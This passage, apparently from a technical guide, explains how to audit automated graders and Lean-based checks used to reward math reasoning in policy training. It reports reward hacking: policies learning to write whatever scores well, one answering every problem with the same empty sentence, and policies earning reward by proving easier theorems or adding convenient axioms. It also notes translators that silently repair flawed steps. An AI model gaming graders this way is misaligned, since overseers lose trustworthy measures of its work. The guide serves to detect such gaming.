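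Small samples leave a grader's error rate uncertain. In AQA's data, one examiner differed from the senior mark on 9 of 26 seeds (responses with a known senior mark) for a two-mark question. The 95% confidence interval for that examiner's error rate runs from about 19% to 54%, and AQA's new statistical method gave no strong evidence of inconsistent marking. For questions worth one to three marks, the method needs between 13 and 116 seeds for 80% assurance of detecting marking errors, and between 29 and 265 for 99%. AQA considers the samples needed for 95% to 99% assurance impossibly large for human examiners. An automated grader can easily mark thousands of seeds, so most of the effort goes into having experts confirm the labels.

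The developer should also decide in advance when to stop using the grader. Suppose an FPR of 5% is acceptable and 20% isn't. If the developer plants 60 errors and rejects any grader that misses seven or more, there is about a 3% chance of rejecting a grader with an FPR of 5%, and about the same chance of keeping one with an FPR of 20%.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors are probably easier to catch than errors a policy makes itself. The steps after a planted error still follow from the original correct step, so they may contradict the error. The person or model planting errors also chooses ones that come to mind, which the policy might never make. This may partly explain why GPT-4.1 accepted far more of the natural errors in *Hard2Verify* than of the ones Mittal and Arike planted.

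How researchers induce errors affects which kinds they get. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) annotated 2,429 chains of reasoning, some from models under four kinds of attack, and found that each attack produced a distinct pattern of errors. A grader that catches one kind of planted error may therefore miss others.

To make planted errors more realistic, the developer can cut each solution off at the wrong step, or have the policy continue from it so that later steps build on the mistake. The planted steps should also be about as probable under the policy as its natural errors. If they are much less probable, the grader may reject them for sounding odd.

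Including natural errors is better still. One way to find them is to sample many solutions to the same problem. When several reach the same wrong answer, they often contain the same tempting mistake, which an expert can locate. This method misses errors in solutions that reach the right answer, so experts have to read some of those solutions too. They won't have to read many for Olympiad-level problems, where Zheng and colleagues found that such errors are common.

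*LeanPRM* offers another source of wrong steps. A model writes a proof in small Lean steps and explains each one in ordinary mathematical language. If Lean rejects the proof because the mathematics is false, unjustified or incomplete, the explanation of the first failing step becomes a wrong step from a real attempt. But these explanations have to match the Lean code line by line, so they may not read like a policy's usual solutions.

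The developer should also choose the errors at random or with a different grader. Lightman and colleagues collected wrong solutions that their PRM scored highly, which is a good way to find useful training data. Using this method to audit the same PRM would exaggerate its FPR, because the sample would over-represent errors that the PRM had already missed.

### Watching a grader in use

A grader can pass an audit before training and still fail later, because the policy learns to write whatever scores well. The simplest warning sign is a score that rises while accuracy on separate problems with known answers does not improve. One policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained collapsed within 100 training steps, so it makes sense to check every 10 or 20 steps.

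Average accuracy can hide the problem if the policy is also getting better. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 solutions score above 0.9 at the start of training, and 140 of those are right. Later, 800 of 1,000 score above 0.9, and 240 of those are right. The number of high-scoring solutions that are right has risen, but their share of all high-scoring solutions has dropped from 70% to 30%. Tracking this share, along with the average score of wrong solutions, would expose the decline.

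Rewording shows how much of a rise in score comes from style. The developer paraphrases samples from both the trained and the untrained policy and calculates

style share = [(T − T′) − (U − U′)] / (T − U),

where T and U are the average scores of the trained and untrained policies' solutions, and T′ and U′ are their scores after rewording. Subtracting U − U′ removes the effect that rewording has on any solution.

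These averages don't show what the policy has learned to do, so someone also has to read the output. A good sample is 50 random solutions that have a wrong answer and a score above 0.9. A fault that occurs in 5% of such solutions has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in the sample. Reading even a few would have revealed the policy that answered every problem with the same empty sentence.

A second grader can help find errors that the training grader misses, provided that the two are as different as possible. For example, a developer training a policy with a PRM might compare the PRM with a critic model from another family and have experts read the solutions on which the two models disagree. If the PRM approves more and more solutions that the critic rejects, the policy may be exploiting the PRM.

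Comparing two graders also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both miss. Suppose experts confirm 60 errors flagged by grader A and 50 flagged by grader B, with 40 in common. B caught 40 of A's 60, or two thirds. If B caught two thirds of all errors, its 50 imply a total of 75. A and B found 70 between them, so both missed about five. The true number of missed errors is probably higher, because graders tend to miss the same ones.

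### Checks that ignore style

Some checks give the same result however a step reads. The simplest is substitution, which rules out −1 in the square-root example.

If a step claims that two expressions are always equal, a program can check the claim by calculating both at random values. Two different cubic polynomials can agree at no more than three points, so if a step wrongly claims that two cubics are equal, testing one random whole number from 1 to 1,000 will reveal the mistake at least 99.7% of the time. The same test could expose a step like the one in *Hard2Verify*, which treats two expressions as equal everywhere because they are equal at one point.

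A program can also search for counterexamples to general claims. One of the flawed proofs in Inglis and Alcock's study relied on the claim that every number of the form 4k + 1 is divisible by a prime of the same form. A program that tried 5, 9, 13 and so on would find a counterexample, 9, on its second attempt.

Finding no counterexample is weaker evidence than finding one. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41².

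All these methods test whether a claim is true, so they can pass a bad argument for a true claim. For example, a calculator will confirm that 16/64 = 1/4 even if the solution got there by cancelling the sixes. To catch the invalid step, the program has to test that rule on other fractions, such as 26/64.

### Translating steps into Lean

A proof checker such as Lean can verify a much wider range of steps, including general claims that no finite number of examples can settle. But the step first has to be translated into Lean, usually by a language model, and a mistranslation can make a wrong step pass.

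A faithful translation of the wrong line in the square-root example would be "for every real number x, √(x + 2) = x if and only if x = 2 or x = −1." This is false because −1 doesn't satisfy the equation. But the translator might add the condition that x ≥ 0, which seems harmless because a square root can't be negative. The condition excludes −1, so the statement becomes true and Lean accepts it, even though the written step is still wrong.

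In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) tested how often translators correct mistakes in this way. They made 2,637 small edits to problems and proofs, changing a number, reversing a symbol or deleting the reason for a step. For example, one proof went from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, and they changed the 14 to 16. A faithful translation would keep the 16, and Lean would then reject the step. The seven models they tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, often restored the original instead of translating the edit. Developers can run the same test on their own translator before relying on it.

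Other researchers have added checks on the translation. In *HERMES* (2025), a model translates each step into Lean and then back into ordinary language, and another check compares the result with the original step. The comparison would catch the added condition x ≥ 0 only if it treated the condition as a real change. A second language model and a human expert both checked the meaning of the problem statements in *MathAdv* (2026).

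Many steps never reach the proof stage because they aren't successfully translated into Lean. In *Safe* (2025), a model translated 30,809 of 43,652 steps (71%) into statements that Lean could read. GPT-4o-mini judged that 81% of those translations kept the meaning well, so about 57% of all steps had a translation judged good. If the failures were independent, Lean could read every step in only about 3% of ten-step solutions.

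Even with a good translation into Lean, the software may find neither a proof that a step is true nor a proof that it is false. A developer who counts every undecided step as wrong will reject many correct ones.

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs step by step and explains the result in ordinary language. It also shows students how it interpreted each step so they can spot mistranslations. In a test on 137 proofs, it rarely passed wrong ones, but it flagged 11 of the 56 correct proofs as wrong and 4 as incomplete, or 27% altogether. Lean-based checking can therefore have a low FPR and still reject too many correct proofs to be used without review.

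Translation into Lean has improved quickly. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) reports that translating a research paper in February 2026 was hard and produced very poor code. By November it had become much easier, and more than a dozen mathematicians in Taylor's research community had verified papers in Lean. After about ten hours of classes, Taylor could confidently check that the AI-written code expressed his results correctly. The 2025 figures for *Safe* therefore probably understate what current models can do, though better translators may also be better at repairing a flawed argument without flagging the change.

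### The withdrawn manuscripts

A small error can go unnoticed until after a manuscript is released. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an AI model and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, including by repairing proofs and correcting statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

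It is unclear who found the sign error or how. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians and withdrew papers it couldn't repair, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reported.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that about 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. This is weak evidence that Lean kept errors out of the papers that used it. All three withdrawals came from one mistake, and since 55% of the papers had no Lean code, a single mistake would more likely than not have started in a paper without it even if Lean made no difference.

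A wrong sign is also the kind of error that Gui and colleagues planted. If a model had translated the flawed argument into Lean, it might have corrected the sign. Any theorem that Lean then accepted would be true, but the written argument would still be wrong. That may not matter to a mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem holds, but for a step-level grader it would be a false positive.

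The presence of Lean code isn't enough either. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers presents a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't establish the conjecture.

A statement can also look right but be wrong. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This mistake makes a true theorem impossible to prove, unlike the added condition x ≥ 0, which makes a false step provable.

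The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists basic checks. The code should be in a proper Lean repository and compile without errors, the build should include the file with the main theorem, and the proof should use only Lean's standard axioms. Comparator, a tool listed in the Lean software index Reservoir, checks a submitted proof against a fixed theorem and a list of permitted axioms. This stops a policy from earning a reward by proving an easier theorem or adding a convenient axiom, as long as the fixed theorem states the intended result.

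### What each test cannot show

| Test | What remains unknown even after a good result |
|---|---|
| Two-by-two test | Whether the grader ignores other features of style, such as layout, length or notation |
| Changes to the question | Whether the grader checks the algebra between the question and the answer |
| Planted errors | How the grader handles mistakes that nobody thought to plant |
| Score against accuracy | Whether right answers come from sound reasoning |
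| Rewording | Whether the part of the score that survives comes from better mathematics or from features such as length and layout |
| Reading high-scoring failures | Whether the reader has missed the same plausible errors as the grader |
| Comparing unlike graders | How many errors all the graders miss |
| Substitution and numerical tests | Whether the reason given for a true claim is valid |
| Counterexample search | Whether a counterexample exists outside the range searched |
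| Lean | Whether the formal statement means the same as the written step |
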